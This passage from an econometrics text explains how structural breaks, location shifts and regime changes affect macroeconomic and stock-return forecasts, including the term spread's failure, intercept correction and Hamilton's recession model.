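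Stable but weak relations could produce a similar gap, which weakens this argument. The predictor adds six coefficients, which raise the MSFE by about 2% on average. A predictor that explains 2% of the remaining variance would pass the significance test about two times in three, but would only break even out of sample. If 74% of the predictors had stable effects of about this size, adding them would lower the MSFE in about half of those cases, or 37% of all pairs.

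### The term spread stops working

*Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (Stock, 2004) reports a much larger failure. The table shows the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of four-quarter-ahead forecasts of US GDP growth, divided by the MSFE of an autoregression. Values below 1 mean that the predictor improved on the autoregression.

| Predictor | 1971–84 | 1985–99 |
|---|---|---|
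| Federal funds rate | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| 90-day Treasury bill rate | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| Term spread | 0.48 | 2.51 |
| Real stock return | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Change in house prices | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| Change in real money supply (M2) | 0.57 | 1.41 |

The term spread is the long-term bond rate minus the federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the US central bank steers. Using it to forecast growth halved the MSFE relative to an autoregression in the first period and multiplied it by 2.5 in the second. Useless predictors usually get small coefficients and raise the MSFE by only a few percent. A model has to rely heavily on a predictor to do this much worse than an autoregression. The term spread therefore probably did predict growth in the 1970s, and then the relation changed.

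Stock notes that a forecaster would have done well to use the term spread through 1984 and house prices afterwards, but this is clear only in hindsight. Simple rules, such as using whichever model did best over the past two years, perform poorly because they often pick a model that was lucky.

### Smaller errors and less predictability

Over the same period, US output became much steadier, a change economists call the Great Moderation. The standard deviation of four-quarter GDP growth was 2.7% in the 1970s and 2.6% in the 1980s, but 1.5% from 1990 to 2001. This period made forecasting easier in some ways but harder in others.

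Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, distinguishes a model's absolute forecasting ability, judged in isolation, from its relative ability, judged against a competitor. We can likewise distinguish absolute predictability, which concerns the size of the errors, from relative predictability, which concerns the gain over a benchmark. The predictability profile is a relative measure because it compares the best forecast with the unconditional one.

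Absolute and relative predictability can move in opposite directions because the MSFE equals $(1 - R^2)$ times the variance of the outcome. Suppose growth has a variance of 10, of which the best forecast explains 6, leaving an MSFE of 4. If the variance later falls to 3 and the explained part to 0.5, the MSFE improves to 2.5, but $R^2$ falls from 0.60 to 0.17 and the profile from 0.46 nats to 0.09.

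The Treasury bill rate in Stock's table probably followed this pattern. If the autoregression's MSFE fell in proportion to the variance of growth, it dropped by about two thirds. The Treasury bill model's MSFE would then have fallen by about 60%, even though the model went from being more accurate than the autoregression to being less accurate. The term spread model's MSFE would have risen by about 60%, so its forecasts would have become worse both in absolute terms and relative to the autoregression.

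D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006) found that statistical models, professional forecasters and Federal Reserve staff all lost much of their advantage over naive forecasts of US inflation and real activity after the mid-1980s. The professionals' forecasts did not depend on one fitted equation, so a predictor found by luck seems unlikely to explain why the advantage shrank for all three at the same time.

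GDP's own dynamics may not have changed. Stock tested the coefficients of an autoregression for quarterly GDP growth from 1959 to 2002 and found no sign of a break (p = 0.98). Smaller shocks alone do not change an autoregression's long-run profile, so the loss of relative predictability in his table seems to come from the other predictors.

Economic policy can cause such a loss of predictability. If a central bank uses a variable that predicts inflation to set interest rates, and successfully offsets the variable's effect, the variable will no longer correlate with later inflation even though it still influences inflation. Rossi cites McLeay and Tenreyro (2019) for this point.

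### Inflation after the mid-1980s

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, trace the change in inflation to a simple model. Inflation $\pi_t$ is the sum of a trend $\tau_t$ that follows a random walk and a temporary component $\eta_t$:

$$\pi_t = \tau_t + \eta_t, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The variances of $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ can both change over time. The estimated shocks to the trend became much smaller after the mid-1980s. It was also difficult to improve on this model's forecasts by adding other variables.

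A numerical example shows how smaller trend shocks affect forecasts. When the variances are constant, the best forecast from past inflation is a weighted average with declining weights, and its one-quarter-ahead MSFE is

$$\sigma_\eta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 4\sigma_\eta^2}\right)$$

A common naive forecast is the average of the last four quarters, whose MSFE is $1.875\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + 1.25\,\sigma_\eta^2$. The variances in this table are invented for illustration.

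| Variance of trend shocks | Variance of temporary shocks | MSFE, best forecast | MSFE, four-quarter average | Gain over the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5.83 | 8.75 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 6% |

The best forecast's MSFE is 72% lower in the second row than in the first, but its advantage over the naive forecast almost disappears. Giving the latest quarter a large weight helps a lot when the trend moves quickly, but a plain average over the past year is nearly optimal when the trend hardly moves.

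The last row is relevant to the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023. If the surge came from large temporary shocks, errors would be almost as big as in the first row, but sophisticated forecasts would still have little advantage. If it came from large trend shocks, errors would also grow, but sophisticated forecasts would regain their old advantage. We therefore can't tell from larger errors alone whether relative predictability has changed. Forecasters would need new estimates of both variances, and a surge of about twelve quarters provides little data for that.

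Whether predictability appears to have changed also depends on the benchmark. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* compares models that predict inflation from real activity with a noncausal autoregression, in which inflation depends on its own future values as well as past ones. Relative to this benchmark, the models' accuracy changed little after the mid-1980s. The paper argues that the noncausal model describes US inflation better. If so, part of the reported change came from using the wrong univariate model as the benchmark.

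Forecasters' absolute performance also varied over time. Rossi plots two-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were too low for most of the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. Their three-quarter-ahead forecasts of GDP growth were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007, but both badly underestimated the recession that followed. Rossi also reports Ng and Wright's finding that the predictors that would have helped in that recession differed from those that help in normal times.

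### Changes in accuracy without changes in coefficients

A break in regression coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. Rossi warns against the common practice of inferring a change in predictability from a change in coefficients, or the reverse.

A predictor x with coefficient $\beta$ explains variance equal to $\beta^2$ times the variance of x. If x starts to vary less, it explains less variance even though $\beta$ is unchanged. If $\beta$ halves while the variance of x quadruples, a re-estimated model explains as much variance as before.

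Rossi therefore recommends testing forecasting performance directly, and measuring it over shorter periods instead of averaging over the whole sample. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test does this for the relative accuracy of two models. It averages the difference between the models' squared errors over a moving window, then compares the largest average with a critical value that accounts for searching many windows.

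This shows that one model did better for a while, but not why. The change in accuracy could reflect changing variances, a policy response or a break in the relation.

### Stock returns: unstable relations or lucky finds?

The search for predictors is a much bigger worry for stock returns, because many people have searched the same data and any true relation is weak. Suppose researchers try 500 independent predictors that have no effect. At the 5% level, about 25 will look significant, and the chance that at least one has a t-statistic above 3 in absolute value is roughly three in four.

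Data mining is more misleading when predictors are persistent. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2015), in *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?*, discuss how it combines with spurious regression, in which two slowly moving series appear related because each spends long periods away from its mean. A search may then select the variables most prone to misleading results.

The predictability of stock returns appears to have changed over time. Rossi reports that Goyal and Welch (2008) found that most models that once predicted US stock returns, especially around the oil shocks of the early 1970s, now do poorly against the historical average return. She also reports that oil prices predicted stock returns in the 1970s but later stopped doing so. Paye and Timmermann (2006) found breaks in the coefficients of return regressions for most of the countries they studied, and the predictable part of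 returns had usually shrunk after the latest break. But we would also expect this shrinkage if the early relations had been partly luck.

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2008) proposed that the mean of the dividend-price ratio had shifted while the ratio's relation to returns had stayed the same. Investors have long expected higher returns when the ratio is above its mean. If the mean falls permanently, a forecaster who still uses the old mean will predict low returns for years. After adjusting the ratio for shifts in its mean, they found that its relation to returns was significant and stable within the sample.

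Ignoring such a shift can greatly distort the estimated coefficient. Suppose the ratio's mean falls halfway through the sample by two of its within-regime standard deviations, while average returns stay the same. By the same calculation as for pooled autocovariances, the ratio's full-sample variance is twice its within-regime variance, but its covariance with returns is unchanged. The estimated coefficient is therefore half the true one, which was constant throughout.

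Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found the adjusted relation hard to exploit out of sample, because a forecaster working in real time has to recognise a shift and estimate its size from little data. The in-sample result alone is not decisive, because the dates of the shifts were chosen after seeing the data, an objection also raised against Perron's break dates.

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to measure how much of the decline comes from luck and how much from real change. They took 97 variables that researchers had used to predict which stocks would outperform others, and compared the returns on portfolios built from these variables in three periods: the original sample, from the end of that sample to publication, and after publication.

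Returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than in the sample itself, and 58% lower after publication. Any effect of data mining should already appear before publication, when few investors know about the result. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on that effect and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research.

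This is some of the clearest evidence for a real change, but the split isn't perfect. Later periods are more likely to fall after publication, and markets may have become more efficient over time for other reasons. McLean and Pontiff also found larger declines for predictors with higher original returns. They count this as support for their explanation, but luck would produce the same pattern, because the predictors with the luckiest original results would decline the most. Luck less easily explains why returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in illiquid and risky stocks, which are costly to trade.

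### Pockets of predictability

Regressions on the whole sample may miss return predictability that comes and goes. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2018), in *Pockets of Predictability*, looked for short periods when returns were predictable. They used the Treasury bill rate to predict daily US stock returns over 63 years and found eight "pockets", which lasted between one month and a year and a half. The pockets covered 11% of the sample, about twice what chance would produce with a 5% test.

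A forecaster can only use pockets that are recognisable while they last. The published version, *Pockets of Predictability* (2023), identifies them in two steps. First, a regression fitted to roughly the last two and a half years produces a forecast each day. The second step compares its recent squared errors with those of a forecast equal to the average past return. If the regression is likely to do better, the day counts as part of a pocket. Farmer and colleagues proposed that pockets arise because investors update their expectations too slowly.

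In a replication published in the Journal of Finance (2025), Nusret Cakici and four co-authors found that the second step of the study's code used data from both before and after each day, so future returns affected which days were assigned to a pocket. They concluded that correcting this error invalidates most of the study's findings.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) accepted in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* that they had made the error. They pointed out that the return forecasts had used only past data. In their view, the error therefore affects whether investors could have found the pockets in real time, not necessarily whether the pockets exist. They compared the pockets to recessions, which economists identify only afterwards but can still study.

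The comparison is too generous, and Farmer and colleagues caution against relying on it too heavily. Selecting days partly by how well the forecast did on and around them makes forecasts look good on those days, even if returns are unpredictable. Suppose a model would explain 0.1% of the variance of daily returns if it were right, but is in fact worthless. It will appear to cut the MSFE by about 0.3% on days selected using a centred window of 250 equally weighted days. For comparison, the largest in-pocket $R^2$ that Farmer and colleagues report in their corrected regressions is about 0.1%.

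With the corrected code, the method produced many very short pockets, and the evidence for predictability became much weaker. Farmer and colleagues responded by making the forecasts less volatile. They cut each forecast to a third of its original value and required pockets to last at least 21 trading days. The revised method found between 20 and 54 pockets, depending on the predictor, which covered 27% to 32% of the sample. Simulations suggested that many of these pockets were noise. Only 11 of the 54 pockets for the dividend–price ratio and 7 of the 20 for the term spread passed this check.

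Inside the pockets, the revised forecasts beat the historical average at the 5% significance level for two of the four individual predictors. A trading strategy based on these forecasts earned between 2.7% and 5.5% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain. The predictability is tiny. An $R^2$ of 0.1% corresponds to about 0.0005 nats, so a forecaster using the 0.05-nat threshold from the earlier examples would have dismissed it.

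In *The Devil in the Details* (2025), Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues then tested how much these results depend on details of the revised method. They varied nine choices, such as the weight on the original forecast and the minimum length of a pocket, and ran all 19,440 combinations. Most combinations did not forecast better than the historical average at the 5% level. The excess return on one strategy that combines the predictors fell from 4.51% to 1.65% a year if the second step included a time trend, and to 1.05% if the forecasts were shrunk towards the historical average instead of zero.

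The count of 19,440 variants is less informative than it sounds, because it depends on which options the critics chose to include, and some are less sensible than others. Some variants allow large negative weights on a forecast, which few people would want. But Farmer and colleagues themselves used the time trend in their 2023 article and shrinkage towards the historical average in an earlier version of their response. Both are fair alternatives, and it is worrying that the results depend so much on them.

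That objection applies to all studies of pockets of predictability. Demetrescu, Georgiev, Rodrigues and Taylor (2019) note that the data determine the dates of the subsamples in such studies. Stock gives an idea of the correction this requires. In a test for a break in one coefficient, the 5% critical value for the t-statistic rises from 1.96 to 2.95 when the break date is unknown.

In the master's thesis *Daily Returns Predictability*, Messore (2025) repeated the analysis with data through 2024. Pockets again became shorter and weaker once the method used only past data, and shrinkage restored part of the performance. These results partly support both sides. Shrinkage still helped with the extra years included, but most of the sample is the one Farmer and colleagues used to develop the method.

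The strongest reason to doubt the evidence from pockets is their performance after 1990. Cakici and colleagues found that typical excess returns across their variants were positive before 1990 and close to zero from 1990 to 2016. With trading costs of 0.1% per transaction, even the original specification produced no significant excess returns in the later period. Investors may have removed the pockets by learning to exploit them, as McLean and Pontiff argue for published predictors. The early pockets may also have resulted partly from how the method was tuned. The decline after 1990 fits both explanations, so pockets are much weaker evidence of changing predictability than the failure of the term spread.

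## Which breaks make forecasts fail

Some breaks barely affect forecasts, while others make them err in the same direction for years. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) reviews a theory in which the lasting failures are caused by location shifts, or changes in the long-run mean.

In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) assume that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies occasionally shift abruptly. Traditional forecasting theory assumes that the model represents the economy well and that the economy will not change over the forecast horizon. Under those assumptions, the model that fits the past best should also forecast best.

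In *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Hendry tells Ericsson (2016) about the failed forecast that led him to the subject. In late 1967 he forecast UK consumer spending for the next two quarters. The finance minister then threatened to raise the sales tax unless consumers spent less. They spent more before the tax could rise, the minister raised it, and spending fell. Hendry's model predicted neither the rise nor the fall in spending, and he says it took him years to understand why such failures are so common.

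### Where forecast errors come from

Take an AR(1) with long-run mean $\mu$ and persistence $\phi$. Suppose that these change to $\mu_*$ and $\phi_*$ just after the forecaster's last observation, $Y_T$. Someone who knew the old parameters exactly would make the following error h steps ahead:

$$(1-\phi_*^h)(\mu_*-\mu) + (\phi_*^h-\phi^h)(Y_T-\mu) + \sum_{i=0}^{h-1}\phi_*^i\,\varepsilon_{T+h-i}$$

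The three terms come from the shift in the mean, the change in persistence and the new shocks. In practice, forecasters also add errors by choosing the wrong model, estimating its parameters and starting from inaccurate data. In *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Hendry (2008) derives the full list of errors for systems of many variables. The table gives the list for a single AR(1), where $\mu_p$ and $\phi_p$ are the values the forecaster's estimates would approach with unlimited data.

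| Source | Contribution to the error | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the long-run mean | $(1-\phi_*^h)(\mu_*-\mu)$ | Not zero |
| Change in dynamics | $(\phi_*^h-\phi^h)(Y_T-\mu)$ | Zero |
| Misspecified mean | $(1-\phi_p^h)(\mu-\mu_p)$ | Zero unless the mean shifted within the sample |
| Misspecified dynamics | $(\phi^h-\phi_p^h)(Y_T-\mu)$ | Zero |
| Estimation of the mean | $-(1-\phi_p^h)$ × estimation error | About zero |
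| Estimation of the dynamics | About $-h\phi_p^{h-1}(Y_T-\mu)$ × estimation error | About zero |
| Mismeasured starting value | About $-\phi_p^h$ × measurement error | Zero if measurement errors average zero |
| New shocks | $\sum\phi_*^i\,\varepsilon_{T+h-i}$ | Zero |

The effect of a mean shift grows with the horizon until it equals the full size of the shift, while the effect of a change in dynamics dies out at long horizons. The latter effect is also proportional to the series' current distance from its mean, so it averages out over times when the series is above and below its mean. If the series is at its mean, a change in persistence doesn't affect the forecast.

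Misspecification usually does limited harm to forecasts. If a model omits a variable that matters but the series is stationary, the omitted effect averages zero around the model's own mean, so the model forecasts about as well as it fitted the past. The omission becomes serious if the mean of the missing variable shifts. Fitting one mean to data with two also biases forecasts. In the shifted white noise from earlier, the whole-sample average is 1 below the current mean, so forecasts based on it will be too low by that amount.

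Estimation error mostly adds variance. For an AR(1) estimated from 100 observations, it raises the one-step MSFE by only about 2%. Hendry considers the effect minor compared with that of breaks, although it matters more when only the few observations since a break are relevant.

Errors in the starting values can be large and one-sided. Ericsson compares the first official estimates of GDP growth with later ones. For the last three quarters of 2008, the first UK estimates were too high by 3 to 5 percentage points at an annual rate, and the first US estimate for the final quarter was too high by 4.4. If quarterly growth has a persistence of 0.5, a 4-point overstatement makes the next quarter's forecast 2 points too high.

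Other versions of the taxonomy divide the sources differently. Clements and Hendry count seven and Ericsson's interview lists nine, but both treat location shifts as the main cause of systematic failure. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) reaches the same conclusion without assuming a particular model.

### A location shift compared with a change in persistence

Suppose the mean of an AR(1) rises by d and the forecaster keeps the old model. The next value is $\mu + d + \phi(Y_{t-1}-\mu-d) + \varepsilon_t$, while the forecast is $\mu + \phi(Y_{t-1}-\mu)$. The error is therefore

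$$(1-\phi)d + \varepsilon_t$$

The current value cancels out, so every one-step forecast has the same bias, no matter how long ago the mean shifted. The bias persists because the model predicts a partial return to the old mean whenever the current value is above it.

The UK Treasury's forecasts went wrong in this way in the late 1980s. A 1986 law made borrowing easier, and consumers spent more than their income for about three years. The Treasury's model kept predicting a return to the old relation between spending and income. Hendry accepts part of the blame because the model used a type of equation he had helped develop.

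With $\phi = 0.5$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 2$, forecasts are too low by 1 on average and the one-step MSFE doubles from 1 to 2. With $\phi = 0.9$, the same shift causes a bias of only 0.2 and an MSFE of 1.04, because the latest value already reflects most of the shift. But as the forecast horizon grows, the bias approaches 2 in both cases.

Now suppose the mean stays the same and persistence changes from $\phi_0$ to $\phi_1$. The error of the old model is

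$$(\phi_1-\phi_0)(Y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

The one-step forecast error averages zero, and its variance is $\sigma^2 + (\phi_1-\phi_0)^2V$, where $V$ is the variance of the series after the break. When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, this gives the one-step MSFE of 1.21 in the earlier table.

Some of these breaks are much easier to detect than others. The location shift with $\phi = 0.5$ moves the average error by three standard errors after nine forecasts. The fall in persistence takes about 400 forecasts to raise the average squared error by three standard errors. But only the fall in persistence reduces predictability, by 0.69 nats one step ahead.

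After the fall in persistence, the errors have an autocorrelation of −0.24, so they switch sign slightly more often than independent errors would. If persistence instead rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the errors have an autocorrelation of 0.63 and come in long runs of the same sign, which a forecaster could easily mistake for a location shift. Checking for one-sided errors would therefore probably flag the rise but miss the fall, even though the fall destroys most of the predictability.

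All this assumes that the mean stays the same. If the intercept c stays at 1 while $\phi$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the mean falls from 10 to 2. This break is also a location shift, and the average forecast error settles at −0.8.

The emphasis on location shifts seems to conflict with Stock and Watson's results, which showed widespread instability but few mean shifts. One reason may be that a one-time shift in a series' level appears in its growth rates or changes as a single outlier rather than a change in mean. Clements and Hendry are also explaining only conspicuous forecast failures. Changes in dynamics could be much more common but rarely cause such failures.

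### Intercept correction and differencing

Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Forecasters made such adjustments by hand for decades, calling them "add factors", before anyone had a theory of why they worked. Hendry used to object to the practice, and at a workshop in 1985 he asked Federal Reserve economists why they would adjust their forecasts if the model was good. His work with Clements on location shifts changed his mind.

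If $e_t$ is the old model's error, the corrected forecast's error is $e_{t+1} - e_t$. After a location shift, $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$ contain the same bias, $(1-\phi)d$, so it cancels and leaves $\varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t$. This difference has variance $2\sigma^2$ because the correction subtracts the latest shock along with the bias.

Differencing the model gives the same forecast. Subtracting one period's equation from the next period's removes the intercept, and the forecast becomes $Y_t + \phi(Y_t - Y_{t-1})$. Castle and colleagues show that, one step ahead, differencing an estimated model in this way is equivalent to adding its latest error to the forecast.

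Neither method helps with the first forecast after a shift, because the old model has not yet made an error that reveals it. From the second forecast on, the old model has an MSFE of $\sigma^2 + (1-\phi)^2d^2$ and the corrected one has $2\sigma^2$. The correction therefore pays only if

$$(1-\phi)^2d^2 > \sigma^2$$

With $\phi = 0.5$, the shift must exceed two standard deviations of the shocks. With $\phi = 0.9$ it must exceed ten, which is more than four standard deviations of the series itself.

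The next table gives the one-step MSFE of four forecasts when $\phi = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, once the series has settled around its new mean.

| Size of shift | Old model | Full correction | Half correction | Repeat the last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.33 |

Repeating the last value as the forecast beats using the old model whenever the shift exceeds one standard deviation of the series. The forecast is biased while the series moves to its new mean, but the bias starts at $\phi(1-\phi)d$, which is smaller than the old model's, and then shrinks. Clements and Hendry say such naive forecasts succeed because the last value, which the economy produced, already reflects every shift so far, including shifts in variables the forecaster doesn't know about. They concede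 that these methods track the outcome closely without really forecasting it.

Correcting by the average of the last m errors adds less variance than correcting by the last error alone. The variance is $\sigma^2(1+1/m)$, but the bias disappears only once all m errors come from after the shift. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, reports that this kind of smoothing can bring large gains. Choosing m involves the same compromise as choosing an estimation window.

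Corrections are riskier at longer horizons. If the forecaster carries the same correction through every step, the smallest shift for which it lowers the MSFE is the same at every horizon, but an unnecessary correction adds more error at longer ones. With $\phi = 0.5$ and no shift, the correction raises the long-horizon MSFE from 1.33 to 5.33. Hendry cites a comparison at Norway's central bank in which simple robust forecasts often beat the bank's large model four quarters ahead but lost to it at twelve.

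Intercept correction can also make forecasts worse after a change in persistence. Adding the last error to the old model's one-step forecast raises the MSFE from 1.21 to 3.01 when $\phi$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but lowers it from 1.84 to 1.37 when $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A forecaster should therefore identify the kind of break before correcting for it.

### Tests on output, unemployment and inflation

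Castle and colleagues estimated models of UK GDP growth on data from 1958 to 2007 and then made 14 one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual growth, from early 2008 to mid-2011. The vector autoregression (VAR) in the table predicts growth, inflation and interest rates from past values of all three. The last column is the square root of the MSFE, and both columns are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Average error | Root MSFE |
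|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −1.13 | 1.65 |
| Autoregression with intercept correction | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| VAR | −1.21 | 2.04 |
| Differenced VAR | −0.02 | 1.14 |
| Repeat the last value | −0.11 | 1.61 |
| Average of twelve forecasts | −0.44 | 1.16 |

Intercept correction cut the autoregression's MSFE by 65%, and differencing cut the VAR's by 68%. Both nearly eliminated the bias, as the theory predicts.

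The theory also predicts that the correction will raise the variance, but the variance (the MSFE minus the squared bias) fell from 1.44 for the plain autoregression to 0.95 for the corrected one. After a single permanent shift, the correction should have roughly doubled it. The variance probably fell because growth collapsed and then recovered, so the errors came in runs in both directions. The results are good evidence that corrections help in a deep recession, but they don't test the trade-off between bias and variance very well.

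UK unemployment over the same recession gave the opposite result. GDP fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and models estimated on data back to 1865 forecast it fairly well. Over 2009–2014, intercept correction raised the VAR's MSFE by 49% and that of a second model, based on a long-run relation between unemployment, real interest rates and growth, by 61%. But robust forecasts were more accurate in 1944–49 and 1975–80, when the unemployment rate had shifted.

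The tests are small, with 14 forecasts of GDP growth and six of unemployment for 2009–2014, and the periods were already known to contain large shocks. The GDP tests also used data as published in July 2011. The first estimates for 2008 overstated growth, so a forecaster at the time would have seen smaller errors and corrected too little.

Recent tests give robust forecasts some further support. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) averaged the forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and added a fraction of the average's most recent error. Adding about half of this error often improved accuracy materially, including in samples before and after 2000. The benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead.

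Liu and Vasnev illustrate their correction with monthly forecasts of air travel in 1953. Adding half the last error to an average of two forecasts reduces its mean squared forecast error from 150 to 103, while adding all of it would have reduced it to 128. They justify the correction by the autocorrelation of the errors, not by a shift in the mean, but half is also a sensible compromise when a shift is possible. If the old model's bias is b and the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the best fraction to add is $b^2/(b^2+\sigma^2)$, which is one half when the bias is as large as a typical shock.

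*TEFL* (2026) tested neural forecasting models that receive their own past errors as inputs. On three datasets with an artificial, steadily growing shift added, this feedback reduced the mean absolute error by 13.0%, 15.7% and 19.5%, more than on the original data. But a steady drift is close to the ideal case for error feedback, because each error predicts the next one very well.

Stevanović's *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) addresses the harder problem of correcting a forecast before the break. US inflation averaged 6.93% in 2021. A standard time-series model, estimated on the full sample and using data up to December 2020, predicted about 3.5%. Adding the model's errors from 1978–79 raised the forecast to 6.83%. Stevanović argues that a forecaster could have chosen 1978–79 as the comparison in real time, because supply chains were under record pressure, commodity prices were rising and monetary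 policy was loose.

The match is impressive, but it is limited evidence for the method because Stevanović chose the episode once the surge had happened, and a different choice would have produced a different forecast. The method also improved forecasts for eight other US price indices, but these are not independent tests because they cover the same surge. A fairer test would also count the times when similar warning signs appeared and inflation stayed low.

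### Objections to robust forecasts

Corrections make forecasts worse when nothing has shifted. Castle and colleagues accept this and compare robust methods to insurance, since they give up some accuracy in normal times for protection when a shift occurs. Hendry adds that forecasters need to make this trade only after a failure, because no correction could have helped earlier. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) proposes a more gradual approach, which combines corrected and uncorrected forecasts and shifts weight towards whichever has recently done better. The weights are learned from past errors, so this presumably works best when shifts last a while.

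Corrections also overreact to outliers and bad data. Suppose $\phi = 0.5$ and the latest figure is 4 too high because of a measurement error. The old model's next forecast will be 2 too high, and the corrected one will be 6 too high. If the surprise were instead the start of a location shift, the corrected forecast would be right on average and the old model's would be 4 too low. The old model's forecast should therefore be lowered in the first case and raised in the second, but Castle and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters cannot distinguish the two cases with a single observation. Higher-frequency data and the pattern of revisions can help distinguish them after a few periods.

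How to measure forecast accuracy is also disputed. Clements and Hendry argue that the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) can rank models differently for levels than for changes. Suppose one model's errors for the next two changes are 2 and −2, and another's are 1.5 and 1.5. The second model has the lower MSFE for changes, 2.25 against 4. But errors in changes add up in the level, so the first model's level errors are 2 and 0, while the second's are 1.5 and 3. The first model therefore has the lower MSFE for levels, 2 against about 5.6. Ericsson found a real example in oil price forecasts, where one model's MSFE was more than four times the other's for levels but less than half the other's for changes.

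This matters for location shifts because scoring forecasts of changes penalizes a steady bias only lightly. Clements and Hendry propose a measure that scores the errors at all horizons jointly and is close to log loss for the whole path. Critics objected that their original argument assumed models with constant parameters and well-behaved errors. Hendry replied that the inconsistency does not depend on those assumptions. The joint measure requires estimating many covariances from few forecasts, and Clements and Hendry mostly use the MSFE. The inconsistency does not arise for one-step forecasts of a single variable, so the AR(1) comparisons above are unaffected.

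### Unpredictable or merely unpredicted

Hendry calls a variable unpredictable from an information set if knowing that information does not change the variable's distribution, so the mutual information between them is zero. Predictability in this sense is a property of the process and the information set. Forecasting a variable requires it to be predictable, but forecasters also need to know how the available information relates to the outcome.

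Hendry gives an example in which national output depends on the exchange rate until some date and on another variable, R, afterwards. Output is predictable throughout, but a forecaster who does not know about the switch and regresses output on both variables estimates a mixture of the old and new relations. Suppose the two variables follow independent random walks, and the data cover 100 periods under the old relation and 10 under the new one. The estimated coefficient on the exchange rate is then about 83% of its old value, although the exchange rate no longer has any effect, and the estimated coefficient on R is only about 17% of its true value. Repeating the last value of output would give unbiased forecasts, even though last period's output does not cause this period's.

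Hendry and Mizon's *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability, which the Oxford Martin School illustrates with dice. Intrinsic unpredictability is ordinary randomness, such as rolling three sixes in a row, which happens once in 216 tries on average. Instance unpredictability concerns rare extremes, such as ten sixes in a row, which will happen eventually but at an unknown time. Extrinsic unpredictability comes from a change in the probabilities, as when a cheat switches on a hidden magnet. Unanticipated structural breaks belong to this last kind.

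We can measure, in nats, both how much predictability a break removes and how much accuracy a forecaster loses by keeping the old model. After the location shift of 2 in the AR(1) with $\phi = 0.5$, one-step predictability is still 0.14 nats, but the old model's bias adds 0.50 nats of loss per forecast. A forecaster who learns the new mean can recover all of that loss. When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the old model's wrong coefficient adds only 0.11 nats of loss, but predictability itself falls by 0.69 nats, which no improvement to the model can recover.

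Castle and colleagues point out that forecasters can predict a break only if relevant information exists, is available in time and already has a place in the model. When Hendry made his forecasts in late 1967, the finance minister had not yet threatened to raise the sales tax. By the time spending fell in the second quarter of 1968, the threat was public, but Hendry's model could not incorporate it.

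## Regime-switching models

Old data become useful again when a regime recurs. A forecaster with records of five past recessions can use them to estimate how output will behave in the sixth, but still has to recognise that it has begun.

### Hamilton's model of recessions

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled growth in US output as switching between a state with positive average growth and a state with negative average growth. Nobody observes the state directly, so forecasters must infer it from the growth figures. The original model also lets growth depend on its own recent past. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, sets out a simpler version:

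$$y_t = m_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $s_t$ is 1 in an expansion and 2 in a recession, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average growth rates in the two states, and the shocks are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The state follows a Markov chain, so the probability of each state next quarter depends only on the state this quarter. An expansion continues with probability $p_{11}$ and a recession with probability $p_{22}$. Since an expansion has the same chance of ending in every quarter, its expected duration is $1/(1-p_{11})$ quarters.

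The table gives estimates for US GDP growth from 1947 to 2004, in percent at an annual rate. The first column uses only the growth figures. The second uses the official recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

| | From GDP growth alone | From official dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in expansions | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| Average growth in recessions | −0.48 | −1.2 |
| Standard deviation of shocks | 3.34 | 3.5 |
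| Probability that an expansion continues | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probability that a recession continues | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Expected length of an expansion (quarters) | 12.5 | 20 |
| Expected length of a recession (quarters) | 3.8 | 4.5 |

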